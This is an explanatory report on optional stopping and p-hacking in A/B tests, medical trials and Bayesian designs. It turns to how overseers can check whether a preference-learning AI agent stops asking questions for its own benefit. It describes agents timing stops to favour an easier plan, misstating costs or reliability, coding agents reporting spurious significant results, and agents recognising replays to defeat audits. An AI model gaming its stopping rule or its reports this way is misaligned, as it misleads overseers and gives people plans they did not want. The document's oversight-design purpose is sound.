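The gridworld agent avoided its parents because their answer would have lowered its score. Experimenters can have a similar motive, since more data might undo a result they like. On one commercial testing platform, many of them seem to have ended tests as soon as the numbers looked good, but a study of another platform found no sign of this. Medical trials that stop early because a treatment seems to work overstate its benefit, often by a lot. This happens even when the stopping rule is honest, so an exaggerated result doesn't by itself show that anyone stopped out of self-interest.

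### Stopping A/B tests at a good moment

In an A/B test, a company randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of its website and compares how many click or buy. Analysts usually judge the difference by its p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two versions were equally good. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

That convention limits false alarms to 5 percent only if the analyst looks once, at a sample size fixed in advance. Suppose the versions are equally good, and the analyst checks at regular intervals and stops at the first significant result. With five checks, the chance of a false alarm is 14 percent, and with twenty it is 25 percent. With no limit on the number of checks, a false alarm is eventually certain. Stopping once the p-value is significant is a form of p-hacking, which means using practices that produce significant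 results where there is no real effect.

Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018), in *p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing*, looked for this habit in 2,101 experiments that companies started on the Optimizely platform in April 2014. The platform's dashboard showed a confidence figure (one minus a one-sided p-value) for each new version, rounded to a whole percentage. It labelled a version a winner at 95 percent and a loser at 5 percent. Experimenters could check the results and stop at any time.

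A link between high confidence and stopping wouldn't prove that one caused the other. An experimenter who had planned the sample size well would also tend to finish at about the time the result became significant. Berman and colleagues therefore used a regression-discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a threshold. A test at 89.4 percent confidence and one at 89.6 percent differ only by luck, but the dashboard shows 89 for the first and 90 for the second. If experimenters are much more likely to stop the second test that day, the displayed number is probably the reason. In its simplest form, the model is

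log-odds of stopping = α + β_D·D + β_X·X + β_DX·D·X

X is the distance from the threshold, D is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, and α varies between experimenters. β_D is the jump at the threshold.

When the new version was winning, the odds of stopping rose roughly 5- to 8-fold at 90 percent confidence in the comparisons where a model with curved trends found a jump. Evidence of a jump was weaker at 95 percent, and there was none at 99 percent. When the new version was losing, the only jump came at 1 percent, the strictest of the three thresholds. Experimenters stopped on weaker evidence when the new version was winning than when it was losing, much like the assistant that stops asking when the quick plan leads and keeps asking when it trails.

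The evidence for the jump is weaker than it looks from the headline figures. Berman and colleagues fitted straight and curved trends over 15 ranges around each threshold. At the 90 percent threshold, 9 of the 29 resulting estimates passed a lenient significance test (p below 0.1) and 4 passed the usual one. The ranges overlap, so these results aren't independent.

The researchers then estimated that 57 percent of experimenters stopped because of the threshold. That estimate covers only the 373 of 916 accounts that had a test close to 90 percent confidence, and it comes from the range with the strongest evidence of a jump. A revised version from December 2018, *p-Hacking in A/B Testing*, estimates the share at 73 percent from the same number of experiments.

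### What the early stops did to the results

To measure the harm, Berman and colleagues estimated that about 73 percent of the tests compared versions with no real difference. Of the results that reached the 90 percent threshold, 38 percent were false discoveries, where the apparent effect didn't exist. They then repeated the calculation using each test's effect on the day before it stopped, adjusted for the final sample size, and got 33 percent.

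The gap of 5.2 percentage points is an average over all experimenters. If 57 percent of them caused all of it, the rate among them rose by 5.2/0.57, or about 9 points, to 42 percent. If the share was 73 percent, the rise was about 7 points, to the 40 percent reported in the revised version. The two versions give different shares of experimenters who stopped improperly, but both are consistent with the same overall gap.

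Most of the false discoveries would have happened anyway, because most of the ideas that companies tested didn't work. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* examined 2,766 experiments and found that 18 to 25 percent of results significant at the 5 percent level were false, again mainly because about 70 percent of the effects were truly zero. An overseer who saw many false winners therefore couldn't infer that the experimenters had stopped when the result suited them.

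Berman and colleagues suggest two explanations. Some experimenters may not know that repeated checking invalidates the p-value. Others, such as an advertising agency testing its own campaign or an employee who wants to look competent, may gain from a positive result. Media companies were more likely to stop at the threshold and technology companies less likely, but the data don't show who ran each test for whom, so the researchers can't tell ignorance from self-interest.

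Tests with large gains ran longer than tests with small ones. This is odd for companies that want to maximise profit, because it delayed the most valuable changes. Berman and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped early to secure a small, lucky gain before it disappeared. They also offer innocent explanations, such as distrust of results that seem too good to be true.

### A platform where nobody seemed to peek

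Miller and Hosanagar (2025), in *An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing*, studied 2,270 experiments by 242 firms on a different platform and found essentially no p-hacking. If firms had stopped tests as soon as the p-value fell below a threshold, many of the final p-values should have been just under it. The researchers found no such cluster, even among the more than 16,000 final p-values for all the outcomes the platform measured. Their simulations suggest that they would have detected even a modest amount of p-hacking.

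This platform also gave firms a reason to stop a test. An earlier working paper, *A meta-analytic investigation of p-hacking in e-commerce experimentation* (2020), reports that the dashboard changed a result's label from "pending" to "actionable", in a different colour, as soon as confidence passed 95 percent. Yet the median test in that version of the data ran for 28 days and ended with a p-value of 0.41, far from significant.

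Berman and colleagues' data are more sensitive because they show what each experimenter saw every day, including the days when a test continued. Miller and Hosanagar have the better measure of what firms cared about, since each firm had a designated target outcome. Berman and colleagues used clicks anywhere on the page, Optimizely's default, and didn't know whether that was the experimenter's real goal. Experimenters who were watching another measure wouldn't have reacted to clicks, though, so this should have hidden a jump.

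The platforms also had different customers. Miller and Hosanagar suggest that economic incentives and learning within firms may explain why they found less p-hacking than there is in academic research. A shop that adopts a useless change suffers the consequences, whereas a researcher who publishes a false result often doesn't. The two studies support the claim that some experimenters stop when the results look good, but not that most do.

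All these records come from people, so they don't show how an AI agent that ran its own data analyses would behave. Researchers could look for the same kind of jump in a daily log of the agent's results.

### A test that allows peeking

Optimizely changed its statistics instead of trying to change its customers. *Peeking at A/B tests* (2017) describes the method, the mixture sequential probability ratio test, which the platform has used since January 2015. It builds on Wald's wartime work and tracks a ratio:

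Λ = average over possible effects of [ P(data | effect) / P(data | no effect) ]

The average uses weights that the designer sets in advance. If there is no effect, Λ has an expected value of 1 at every stage, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The same reasoning limits how often an agent can reach a favourable posterior. An experimenter can therefore check constantly and stop as soon as Λ reaches 20, while keeping the false-alarm rate at or below 5 percent. But the test requires stronger evidence at any one check than the ordinary test does.

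Berman and colleagues point out that such methods limit the damage from stopping at a convenient moment but don't discourage anyone from doing it. They doubt that a stricter threshold would work as well, because experimenters had already ignored the platform's 95 percent standard and stopped at 90.

### Trials that stop early because a treatment seems to work

Doctors have a better reason than web designers to look at results early. If a new drug saves lives, every patient added to the comparison group goes without it. But stopping early can also benefit the people running the trial, who finish sooner, spend less and may have a striking result to publish.

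*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 that hadn't, covering the same 63 medical questions. The reviewers who matched the trials didn't know the results. For each question, the researchers divided the relative risk in the trials that stopped early by the relative risk in the others. Relative risk is the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it.

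The average ratio was 0.71. If the other trials found that a treatment cut risk by 20 percent, the truncated trials would typically report a cut of 43 percent. If the others found no benefit at all, the truncated trials would report a cut of 29 percent. For 39 of the 63 questions, the other trials combined showed no statistically significant benefit.

The exaggeration was greatest in trials with fewer than 500 outcome events, such as deaths or heart attacks. It seemed smaller in trials with a formal stopping rule, but this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the number of events. Of the truncated trials, 68 percent appeared in one of five leading journals, compared with 30 percent of the others. An earlier review, *Randomized trials stopped early for benefit*, found that reports of such trials often omitted important information about the decision to stop.

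### Why a sound rule also exaggerates

Several statisticians objected in letters to the journal JAMA, published together as *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2010). Berry, Carlin and Connor argued that the comparison was circular. A trial stops early only if its results are very good, so sorting trials by whether they stopped early also sorts them by their results. They likened this to moving every patient who did well into the treatment group and then announcing that the treatment worked.

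A calculation made for this report shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a treatment works, and many identical trials each have about an 80 percent chance of detecting the benefit. Experimenters check each trial once, halfway through, and stop it then only if the treatment is ahead with a p-value below about 0.005.

| Group of trials | Share of trials | Average estimate of the benefit (truth = 1) |
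|---|---|---|
| Stopped halfway | 21% | 1.70 |
| Ran to the end | 79% | 0.91 |
| All trials | 100% | 1.07 |

The truncated trials exaggerate the benefit by 70 percent, even though nobody has misbehaved and the rule is strict. The completed trials understate it because those with the luckiest early results were stopped, so comparing the two groups makes the exaggeration look even larger. Across all the trials, the average is only 7 percent too high. This is why Goodman, Berry and Wittes wrote in their letter that bias is a property of a procedure, not of a selected subset of its results. They also warned that leaving truncated trials out of a review would create a bias.

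Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming accepted that trials stopped early tend to overstate a treatment's effect, but noted that statisticians already had ways to correct for this. They thought it would be unethical to keep withholding a life-saving treatment just to measure its benefit more precisely.

In their reply, Guyatt, Bassler and Montori said that all four letters conceded the overstatement and disputed only its size and the remedy. When they compared the truncated trials with all trials, including the truncated ones, the ratio was still 0.85. They also argued that real trials may not be as orderly as simulated ones. For example, a publicised success can discourage further trials, and investigators may apply a stopping rule loosely. Their group restated its position in *Reflections on meta-analyses involving trials stopped early for benefit* (2013).

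The critics are right that we can't tell from the ratio of 0.71 how many trials stopped for the wrong reasons. But a doctor who reads a single truncated trial sees the exaggerated figure, usually without a correction. The statistical argument doesn't help that doctor unless the people reporting the trial correct the figure.

### Boundaries and monitoring committees

Medical researchers use two safeguards to prevent people who would gain from stopping a trial from making that decision. The first is a boundary, which the trial's designers set before they see any data and which specifies how strong the evidence must be to stop at each interim check. The table gives the p-value needed to stop at each of five equally spaced checks under three plans.

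| Check | Ordinary threshold | Same stricter threshold each time | O'Brien–Fleming boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.041 |
| Overall chance of a false alarm | 14% | 5% | 5% |

The 1979 O'Brien–Fleming boundary makes stopping very hard at first and leaves the final test almost unchanged. It suits trials because early results fluctuate most and come from the fewest patients.

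The other safeguard is an independent monitoring committee, usually doctors and statisticians with no stake in the result. The committee sees the interim results and recommends whether to continue. The sponsor and the investigators don't see those results, so they can't choose to stop when the treatment happens to be ahead. The committee also considers evidence that a formula would miss, such as side effects or results from another trial.

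A committee protects the trial only if it is independent. Of the 91 truncated trials that Bassler and colleagues studied, 64 reported having a committee, and at least three of those committees included a representative of the sponsor. Committees can prevent someone from choosing or ignoring the stopping rule after seeing the results, but they can't prevent the exaggeration in the earlier example, because stopping on good results is enough to cause it.

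### The US regulator's draft rules for Bayesian trials

In a Bayesian trial, the decision to stop can depend on a posterior probability instead of a p-value. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on such trials in January 2026, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. The draft isn't binding. It expects the sponsor to state in advance what counts as success, typically in the form

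Pr(d > a) > c

where d is the size of the treatment's effect, a is the smallest effect that would count as a benefit and c is the required probability. If the trial has interim decisions, the sponsor should specify a criterion for each one.

One method the FDA describes for choosing c is to set it so that an ineffective drug would pass no more than a fixed share of the time, typically 2.5 percent, over all the interim checks combined. With a prior that treats every effect size as equally likely, a cutoff of 0.975 achieves this with one check. With five checks at the same cutoff, the error rate rises to about 7 percent, and the sponsor would have to raise c to about 0.992 at every check to bring it back to 2.5 percent. In more complicated designs, the sponsor finds c by simulating the trial many times.

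Alternatively, the sponsor and the FDA can agree to take the posterior at face value. A probability of 0.98 that the drug works then means a probability of 0.02 that it doesn't, and they must decide whether that risk is acceptable. This makes the prior much more important. The draft warns that the prior affects results more when there is little data, either because the trial is small or because it is checked early. Sponsors should therefore fix and justify the prior in the protocol, and test the design under other plausible priors, including pessimistic ones.

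A sceptical prior, which gives very large effects a low probability, can serve as a stopping boundary. Suppose the prior is centred on zero effect and has as much weight as a fifth of the trial's data, and the trial stops if the posterior probability of a positive effect passes 0.975 at any of five checks. Stopping at the first check would require a one-sided p-value of about 0.003 from the data alone, while 0.016 would be enough at the last. A lucky early result is therefore less likely to stop the trial, as under the O'Brien–Fleming boundary.

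Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, tells sponsors that under the draft they may use Bayesian methods but must justify their success criteria and priors and show in advance how the design is likely to perform.

### Whether a Bayesian can ignore the reason for stopping

The FDA's two approaches reflect an old disagreement. Many Bayesians hold that the reason for stopping is irrelevant once the data are in, because it doesn't change the probability of the data under any hypothesis. The assistant that asks until the quick plan leads by one answer is an example, because its posterior of 0.80 is correct whenever it stops. Critics focus on the people who wanted the careful plan, a quarter of whom get the quick one.

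Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld asked in *Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion* (1996) whether a Bayesian could design an experiment that was certain to raise the probability of a chosen hypothesis. With ordinary probabilities this is impossible, because the average posterior must equal the prior. They showed that it is possible under a looser theory, in which infinitely many possibilities can each have a probability of zero and yet together be certain. Someone with such beliefs might pay to avoid free evidence, contrary to Good's theorem.

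This exception matters in practice because the flat prior is popular. It treats every effect size from minus infinity to infinity as equally likely, which no ordinary probability distribution can do. Under a flat prior, the posterior probability that the new version of a website is better equals one minus the one-sided p-value. An analyst who stops once either version reaches 97.5 percent will therefore pick a winner between two equally good versions as often as someone who stops at a two-sided p-value of 0.05, and given enough time, both will always pick one.

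A proper prior can also mislead if the analyst chooses it for convenience. Suppose an analyst assumes that half of all ideas work, but the true share is 27 percent, as Berman and colleagues estimated for Optimizely. In the simplest case, where an idea has either one known effect or none, a reported probability of 90 percent should be only 77 percent. An analyst who stops at 90 percent is left with this error, which more data would usually have reduced.

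Early stopping makes a poor prior more harmful. Suppose true effects are usually small, and the correct prior has as much weight as data from 4,000 visitors. An analyst with a flat prior stops when the reported probability reaches 97.5 percent. The correct probability is 96 percent if that happens after 16,000 visitors, but only 81 percent if it happens after 1,000. An analyst who peeks is more likely to stop early, when the reported figure is least reliable.

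In *Why Optional Stopping Can Be a Problem for Bayesians* (2021), De Heide and Grünwald distinguish several kinds of default prior and find that some handle optional stopping well while others don't. The most serious problems come from priors that depend on the design of the experiment. For example, if an analyst bases the prior on the planned sample size, extending the test also changes the prior, so no single prior applies to the whole experiment.

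Software companies have had a commercial reason to take the more relaxed view. Georgiev (2024) argues in *The frequentist vs Bayesian split in online experimentation* that several of them responded to the problem of peeking by adopting measures with no error guarantees, when they should have repaired the guarantees that peeking had broken. Renaming "confidence" as "probability" gives no protection if the number is the same.

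Fixing the prior in the protocol, as the FDA asks in its draft, also prevents experimenters with a stake in the result from choosing an optimistic prior to reach the cutoff early. Setting a criterion for each interim check limits their choice of when to stop.

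## How an overseer can test whether a stop was principled

Under the FDA's draft, sponsors fix their priors and stopping criteria in advance, so a reviewer can check an early stop against them. An overseer can partly reconstruct such a standard for a preference-learning agent, but no single test catches every way of gaming a stop. Rerunning the calculation can expose false inputs, and asking the person more questions can expose false confidence. An agent that reports everything truthfully and games only the timing of its stop can pass both tests, and the overseer can detect this only by comparing many stops.

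In all seven cases, the agent supplies or controls something that determines when it stops asking questions. The table lists what that is, how the agent could cause an early stop, and which test could reveal this.

| What the agent controls | Distortion that brings an early stop | Where it came up | Test that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a question | Overstating it | Robots, language-model assistants, Bayesian optimisation | Recomputing the decision with the overseer's cost |
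| Reliability of answers | Overstating it under a posterior cutoff, understating it when the rule weighs gain against cost | Questionnaires, robots | Recomputing with the overseer's choice model, or follow-up questions |
| Posterior | Exaggerating the probability of the favoured option | Language-model assistants | Follow-up questions after randomly chosen stops |
| Set of queries | Leaving out informative questions, or spending a budget on irrelevant ones | Robots, questionnaires | Searching a wider set of queries |
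| Timing | Stopping when the favoured option leads | Committee chairs, A/B testers | Comparing the direction of many stops |
| Reward while a question is unanswered | Keeping an easier reward by not asking | The gridworld agent | Checking whether asking changes an action's score when the agent already knows the answer |

### Recomputing the decision

The overseer can recompute a decision by applying their own cost and choice model to the log of questions and answers, then checking whether the rule would have stopped at the same point. The log should come from the software that shows the questions, since an agent that writes its own log could leave things out. The overseer also needs the list of questions the agent considered, to check whether the agent left out a better one.

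The overseer must also decide which rule to run. In the example with the careful plan (A) and the quick plan (B), an agent with a one-step rule stops after one answer whenever a question costs less than 0.3. If a question costs 0.05, the full recursion would have it continue. The agent followed its rule correctly, but the rule was poor, and the designer is responsible for that.

Even with a complete log and an agreed rule, the overseer may not know all the figures the test depends on. Suppose the agent stopped after one answer, and the overseer knows only that the cost of a question is between 0.05 and 0.10. The stop was optimal if the cost is above about 0.073 and premature if it is below, so the overseer can't tell from the log which it was.

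Uncertainty about how reliably the person answers causes the same difficulty. If a question costs 0.05, stopping after one answer is best when answers are right less than about 66 percent of the time or more than about 93 percent. Below 66 percent, more answers teach the agent too little to be worth their cost, and above 93 percent, one answer is nearly enough. An agent could therefore justify the same early stop by claiming that the person is either very unreliable or very reliable.

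When an agent relies on a language model, some of the inputs to its stopping decision may be hard to reproduce. To check the assistant that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues designed, an overseer would have to save the model's list of intents and its scores, or generate new ones with another model. A different list could lead to a different decision.

Recomputation also assumes that the agent based its decision on the probabilities in the log. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed a test of this assumption in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* and applied it to several families of language models on medical diagnosis tasks. They asked a model for the probability that a patient had a condition, then asked it in a separate context to choose an action for the same patient. If the reported probability contains everything the model knows about whether the patient has the condition, also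 knowing the model's action shouldn't improve the prediction.

The actions did help. The models' choices reflected information about the diagnosis that was missing from their reported probabilities, although the gap was small for the strongest models.

An overseer could apply the same test to stopping. Suppose an assistant reports a probability of 0.80 for the quick plan in 200 sessions, each with a different person. It stops asking in 100 sessions, and 90 of those people want the quick plan. It keeps asking in the other 100, where only 70 do. The reports are accurate on average, but the assistant's decisions about when to stop evidently use information that its reported probabilities leave out.

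Yamin and colleagues suggest that validated probabilities could show whether a medical agent fails to ask follow-up questions because it is overconfident or because it treats questions as a burden. But they deliberately assume nothing about what the agent values. An assistant that always stops asking when B leads would pass their test, because its actions follow from its reported probabilities and a preference for B.

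### Follow-up questions after random stops

An overseer can check a reported posterior by asking the person another question after the agent has stopped. Suppose the agent reports a probability of 0.95 for the plan it chose, and everyone agrees that answers are right 80 percent of the time. If the report is correct, the next answer should agree with the agent's choice 77 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2). If the correct probability is only 0.80, the next answer will agree 68 percent of the time.

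One follow-up question provides almost no evidence, since the person will probably agree whether or not the stop was principled. The overseer needs follow-ups in about 145 sessions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent risk of accusing an honest agent. At a penalty of 0.05 per question, that many follow-ups burden people about as much as seven wrong plans. If the overseer follows up one stop in ten, it needs about 1,450 sessions.

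The overseer could ask more questions in fewer sessions. With five follow-up questions per session, the majority of answers should agree with the agent about 90 percent of the time if the report is right, and 77 percent if the correct probability is 0.80. The overseer would then need only about 42 sessions, but 210 questions in total. Asking one question in each of many sessions takes fewer questions overall and spreads them over more people.

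The test is much quicker if the agent overstates how reliable people's answers are. An agent that assumes 95 percent reliability also reports 0.95 after a single answer. Its figures imply that the next answer will agree with the first 90.5 percent of the time, but the true rate is still 68 percent. About 20 sessions are enough to detect a gap that large.

The agent mustn't know in advance which stops the overseer will check, or it could report honestly in those sessions and exaggerate in the others. It also shouldn't write the follow-up questions, because it could choose ones the person is likely to answer in its favour.

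The test also requires new evidence from the person. If 28 percent of people repeat their earlier answer and the rest answer afresh, the agreement rate rises from 68 to 77 percent, and an exaggerated report of 0.95 looks correct. Asking about the same choice in a different way reduces this problem but makes the reliability of the new question less certain.

### Why a calibration test is not enough

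Follow-up questions test whether the agent's probabilities are calibrated, but an agent can pass this test perfectly and still time its stops to favour one plan.

The table covers the assistant that asks at most three questions, stops as soon as B leads, and skips the third question if B can no longer take the lead. It shows what happens on average in 1,000 sessions when half the people want each plan.

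| Plan chosen | Reported probability | Sessions | People who wanted that plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.80 | 580 | 464 (80%) |
| A | 0.80 | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| A | 0.941 | 340 | 320 (94.1%) |

Every reported probability is correct. The bias appears only when the overseer separates people by what they wanted. Of the 500 who wanted A, 116 got B, while only 36 of the 500 who wanted B got A.

Calibration doesn't depend on why the agent stopped, because the reason for stopping doesn't change what the answers mean. In *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018), this means that reported odds of 3 to 1 remain correct at any stopping time.

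*Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017), a preprint of the paper on default priors from the previous section, describes a simulation by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder that shows this. In each of 40,000 simulated experiments, Rouder collected data until the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis or there were 25 observations. The reported odds matched how often each hypothesis was true, just as they did with a fixed sample size. With some default priors this match can break down, so an honest agent with a convenient prior can fail a calibration test that a self-serving agent with the right prior passes.

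The same limitation applies to the error bound in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*. The proof allows the system to choose each question and when to stop by any rule that depends only on the earlier questions and answers. Stopping when the favoured option leads is such a rule, so the bound can hold while the agent influences the outcome.

### The direction of stopping

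To detect selective timing, the overseer can check which plan the shortest sessions end in favour of. If the stopping rule is symmetric and half of people want each plan, a stop after one question is equally likely to be for A or B. The chance that ten such stops are all for B is 1 in 1,024. An overseer who monitors many agents should allow for coincidence, though. Among 100 honest agents with ten one-question stops each, the chance that at least one agent stops for B all ten times is 9 percent.

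This test requires no follow-up questions or knowledge of what people really wanted, and it can also help when the overseer doesn't know the cost of a question. Stopping when B leads by one answer is correct only if a question costs more than about 0.073, while continuing when A leads by one is correct only if a question costs less than that. If an agent regularly does both, no single cost can justify all its decisions, even though each session may look reasonable alone.

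An agent can make the pattern harder to detect by biasing its stops in only some sessions. Suppose the symmetric rule is to stop after one answer, but in a fifth of sessions the agent keeps asking, up to three questions, if that answer favours A. About 56 percent of its one-question stops then favour B, and the overseer needs roughly 500 of them to detect the bias reliably. However, the agent's chance of choosing B rises by only 1.6 percentage points, compared with 8 if it did this in every session.

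An honest agent can also stop much more often after answers for one option than for the other. Suppose 70 percent of people want B and a question costs 0.05. After one answer for B, the probability that the person wants B is 0.903, and under the best rule the agent stops. After one answer for A, the probability that the person wants A is only 0.632, so the agent asks again. Every one-question stop therefore favours B, even though the agent is doing what is best for people on average.

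Unequal stakes can produce the same pattern. Suppose both plans are equally likely, but someone who wants A gets half the value from B, while someone who wants B gets nothing from A. At a cost of 0.05, the best rule accepts B after one answer in its favor but accepts A only when A leads by two answers. An overseer should therefore compare an agent's stops with the asymmetry expected from the true prior and stakes, not with an even split.

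### Replaying the agent

An overseer may be able to reset an AI agent and show it different answers. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, used this method on agents that analyse data. When they asked four frontier agents for a compelling finding in simulated data with no real effects, the agents reported significant results between 54 and 98 percent of the time.

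After an agent chose an analysis, the researchers restarted it on many subsamples of the data. They then calculated a selection multiplier:

λ = P(agent chooses the analysis | result looks favourable) / P(agent chooses the analysis)

The multiplier λ measures how many times as likely an agent is to choose an analysis when its result is significant. A λ of 1 means that the result doesn't affect the choice. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the reported p-value by λ corrects for the selection. In a test on data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna tried to restrain its own search but was still 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis when the result was significant, so a reported p-value of 0.03 would become 0.073. In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings close to the intended 5 percent.

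These experiments tested how agents choose an analysis, not when they stop collecting data, but an overseer could adapt the method by returning an assistant to the moment after the first answer and reversing that answer. An assistant with a symmetric rule would stop in both versions or in neither. If it stops only when the answer favours B, and half of the replays favour B, λ is 2. Replays take none of the person's time because they reuse or alter existing answers.

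The assistant may have a legitimate reason to stop asking sooner for one plan than for the other. To rule this out, the overseer could also change which plan is less work for the assistant while keeping the person's prior and stakes the same. If the assistant now stops early for the careful plan, its own workload is the likely reason. Gunsilius and colleagues assume that an agent's selection behaviour stabilises as the amount of data grows. An assistant that recognised a replay and behaved differently would defeat the test.

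Auditing the logs of deployed agents is less precise but simpler. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent that helps people run A/B tests. In some sessions it recommended improper methods, such as removing readings from days with unfavourable results. The team now audits completed sessions for such recommendations and for experiments that someone extended after seeing the results. The experimenters in these cases wanted the positive result, so the audit has to cover their requests as well as the agent's suggestions.

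Researchers have tried replays, session audits and belief tests on AI systems, but not to test whether a preference-learning agent stopped for its own benefit. The random follow-ups and the direction test described here are proposals, and their sample sizes come from calculations.

### Fixing the rule before the first answer

Overseers have less manipulation to detect if the agent can't change the stopping rule during the session. Before the first question, someone other than the agent should fix the prior, the choice model, the cost of asking, the permitted questions and the stopping condition. They should also decide what happens if the questions run out before the evidence is strong enough. Otherwise the agent could ask weak questions until they run out and then choose the plan it prefers.

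An agent that chooses its own stopping rule can still favor one plan, even if it must choose before hearing any answers. Suppose that for each person it can stop either after one question or once one plan leads by two answers, and that it can predict from earlier conversations which plan the person wants. It asks one question of people who want A, who then get B 20 percent of the time, and uses the lead of two for people who want B, who then get B 94.1 percent of the time. Both rules are symmetric and the agent follows them exactly, but it chooses B in 57 percent of all sessions instead of 50 percent.

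Research that uses language models as instruments has a similar weakness. A published result may replicate even if the researcher chose the set-up because it gave the desired conclusion. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that ordinary preregistration can't prevent this and proposes preregistering for the next model. For a preference-learning agent, the overseer could use the same stopping rule for everyone, or choose the rule without the agent's advice.

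A fixed rule can have a falling threshold, like the one in McClellan's model, as long as the overseer announces in advance exactly how the threshold will fall.

### Letting the person set the cost and someone else stop

The person knows best what each question costs them, but few people could say whether that cost is 0.05 or 0.10 of a right choice. It would be easier to ask them whether a given improvement is worth the extra questions. After one answer, continuing to a lead of two raises the chance of a right choice from 80 to 94 percent and takes about two more questions on average. Someone who considers that worthwhile has a cost per question below 0.073, which is all the overseer needs to know to judge the stop. The overseer could ask this once and apply the answer to later sessions, though a person's patience may change from day to day.

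*Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* describes the preference-learning system closest to this arrangement. The user sets only the largest loss they will tolerate, and separate components estimate the preferences, choose the next question and decide when to stop. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek separated these components to make the system easy to build into other software, not to control an agent with its own interests. The designer still sets the prior for how noisy the answers are, so an agent in the designer's position could choose a prior that lets it finish early.

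A separate party can also decide when to stop, as monitoring committees do in medical trials. This removes the agent's control over timing, as long as that party has its own choice model and doesn't just read the agent's posterior. The agent may still choose uninformative questions, so the separate party should also be able to reject or replace them.

An overseer's stopping rule can make things worse if the agent expects it and adapts to it. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) studies clients who can leave an AI provider at any time. If a client pays for each completed task and leaves after the first success, the provider receives one payment whichever model it uses. In the leaderboard data analysed in the paper, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 1.22 times as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but cost 3.36 times as much, so the provider would earn more by secretly using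 the weaker model.

Velasevic and colleagues design payments that make the better model more profitable no matter when the client leaves, provided the client's stopping rule belongs to a specified set. They calculated these payments from the leaderboard data but did not test them with a live provider. Their agent controls quality and the client decides when to stop, so the work supports separating these roles only if the agent's reward accounts for the stopping rule.

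### Evidence that remains valid at any stopping time

If the agent must keep control of the timing, the overseer can require evidence that doesn't depend on when the agent stops. An e-value is a number calculated from the data that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains it as the winnings of someone who bets against the hypothesis in a fair game. Large winnings are unlikely if the hypothesis is true, so they count as evidence against it.

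An e-process is a running version of an e-value that remains an e-value whenever the experimenter stops. The ratio Optimizely uses for its A/B tests is one example. If the hypothesis is true, any e-process has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) applies the idea to surveys in which people choose between options with several features, so researchers can stop recruiting respondents as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

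In the two-plan example, the hypothesis is that the person wants A. Each answer for B multiplies the evidence against this hypothesis by four, and each answer for A divides it by four. If the person does want A, the average evidence after one answer is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1, as the definition requires.

| Lead for B | Evidence against "the person wants A" | Most people wanting A who could get B |
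|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 25% |
| 2 | 16 | 6.25% |
| 3 | 64 | 1.6% |

If the overseer requires evidence of at least 20 before the agent may choose B, the agent needs a lead of three. Whenever it decides to stop, it can then give B to at most 1.6 percent of the people who want A. This limit doesn't depend on the prior, so an agent can't weaken it by claiming that most people want B.

The limit depends on the choice model. An agent that assumes answers are 95 percent reliable would calculate evidence of 19 after one answer for B. If answers are right only 80 percent of the time and the person wants A, the evidence averages 3.84 instead of 1, so it isn't an e-value and the guarantee fails. An overseer can protect against this by assuming a low reliability, such as 70 percent. The evidence then remains valid for anyone whose answers are right at least that often, but the agent needs a lead of four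 answers to reach 20.

The requirement for strong evidence has to apply to the plan the agent prefers. If the agent prefers plan B, and B is the default when the evidence is too weak, the agent can get B by asking nothing. An overseer who doesn't know which plan the agent prefers could require strong evidence for both and let the person decide when neither has enough.

The overseer can also use e-values to monitor the agent. For the direction test, they could start at 1, multiply the value by 1.5 whenever a one-question stop favours B, and halve it whenever one favours A. Eight stops in a row for B would bring the value to 25.6, enough to raise an alarm at the 5 percent level. A test with a sample size fixed in advance would require only five in a row. The overseer needs the extra stops to check after every session without increasing the risk of a false alarm.

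*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) uses e-values to monitor whether economic forecasts stay calibrated, and the same approach would work for follow-up questions. The overseer could keep a running total, multiplying it by 0.883 after each answer that agreed with the agent and by 1.391 after each one that didn't. If the agent reported 0.95 when the correct figure was 0.80, the total would take roughly 150 sessions on average to reach 20, about as many as the fixed test needs. With a more dishonest agent, it would usually reach 20 sooner.

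### Tests for experimenters who want a particular result

A valid test can still be worth gaming if the reward for a lucky result is large enough. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) points out that ordinary tests don't discourage a company from running a trial of a drug it knows is useless. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) shows how the standard of evidence and the reward together determine whether such a trial is profitable.

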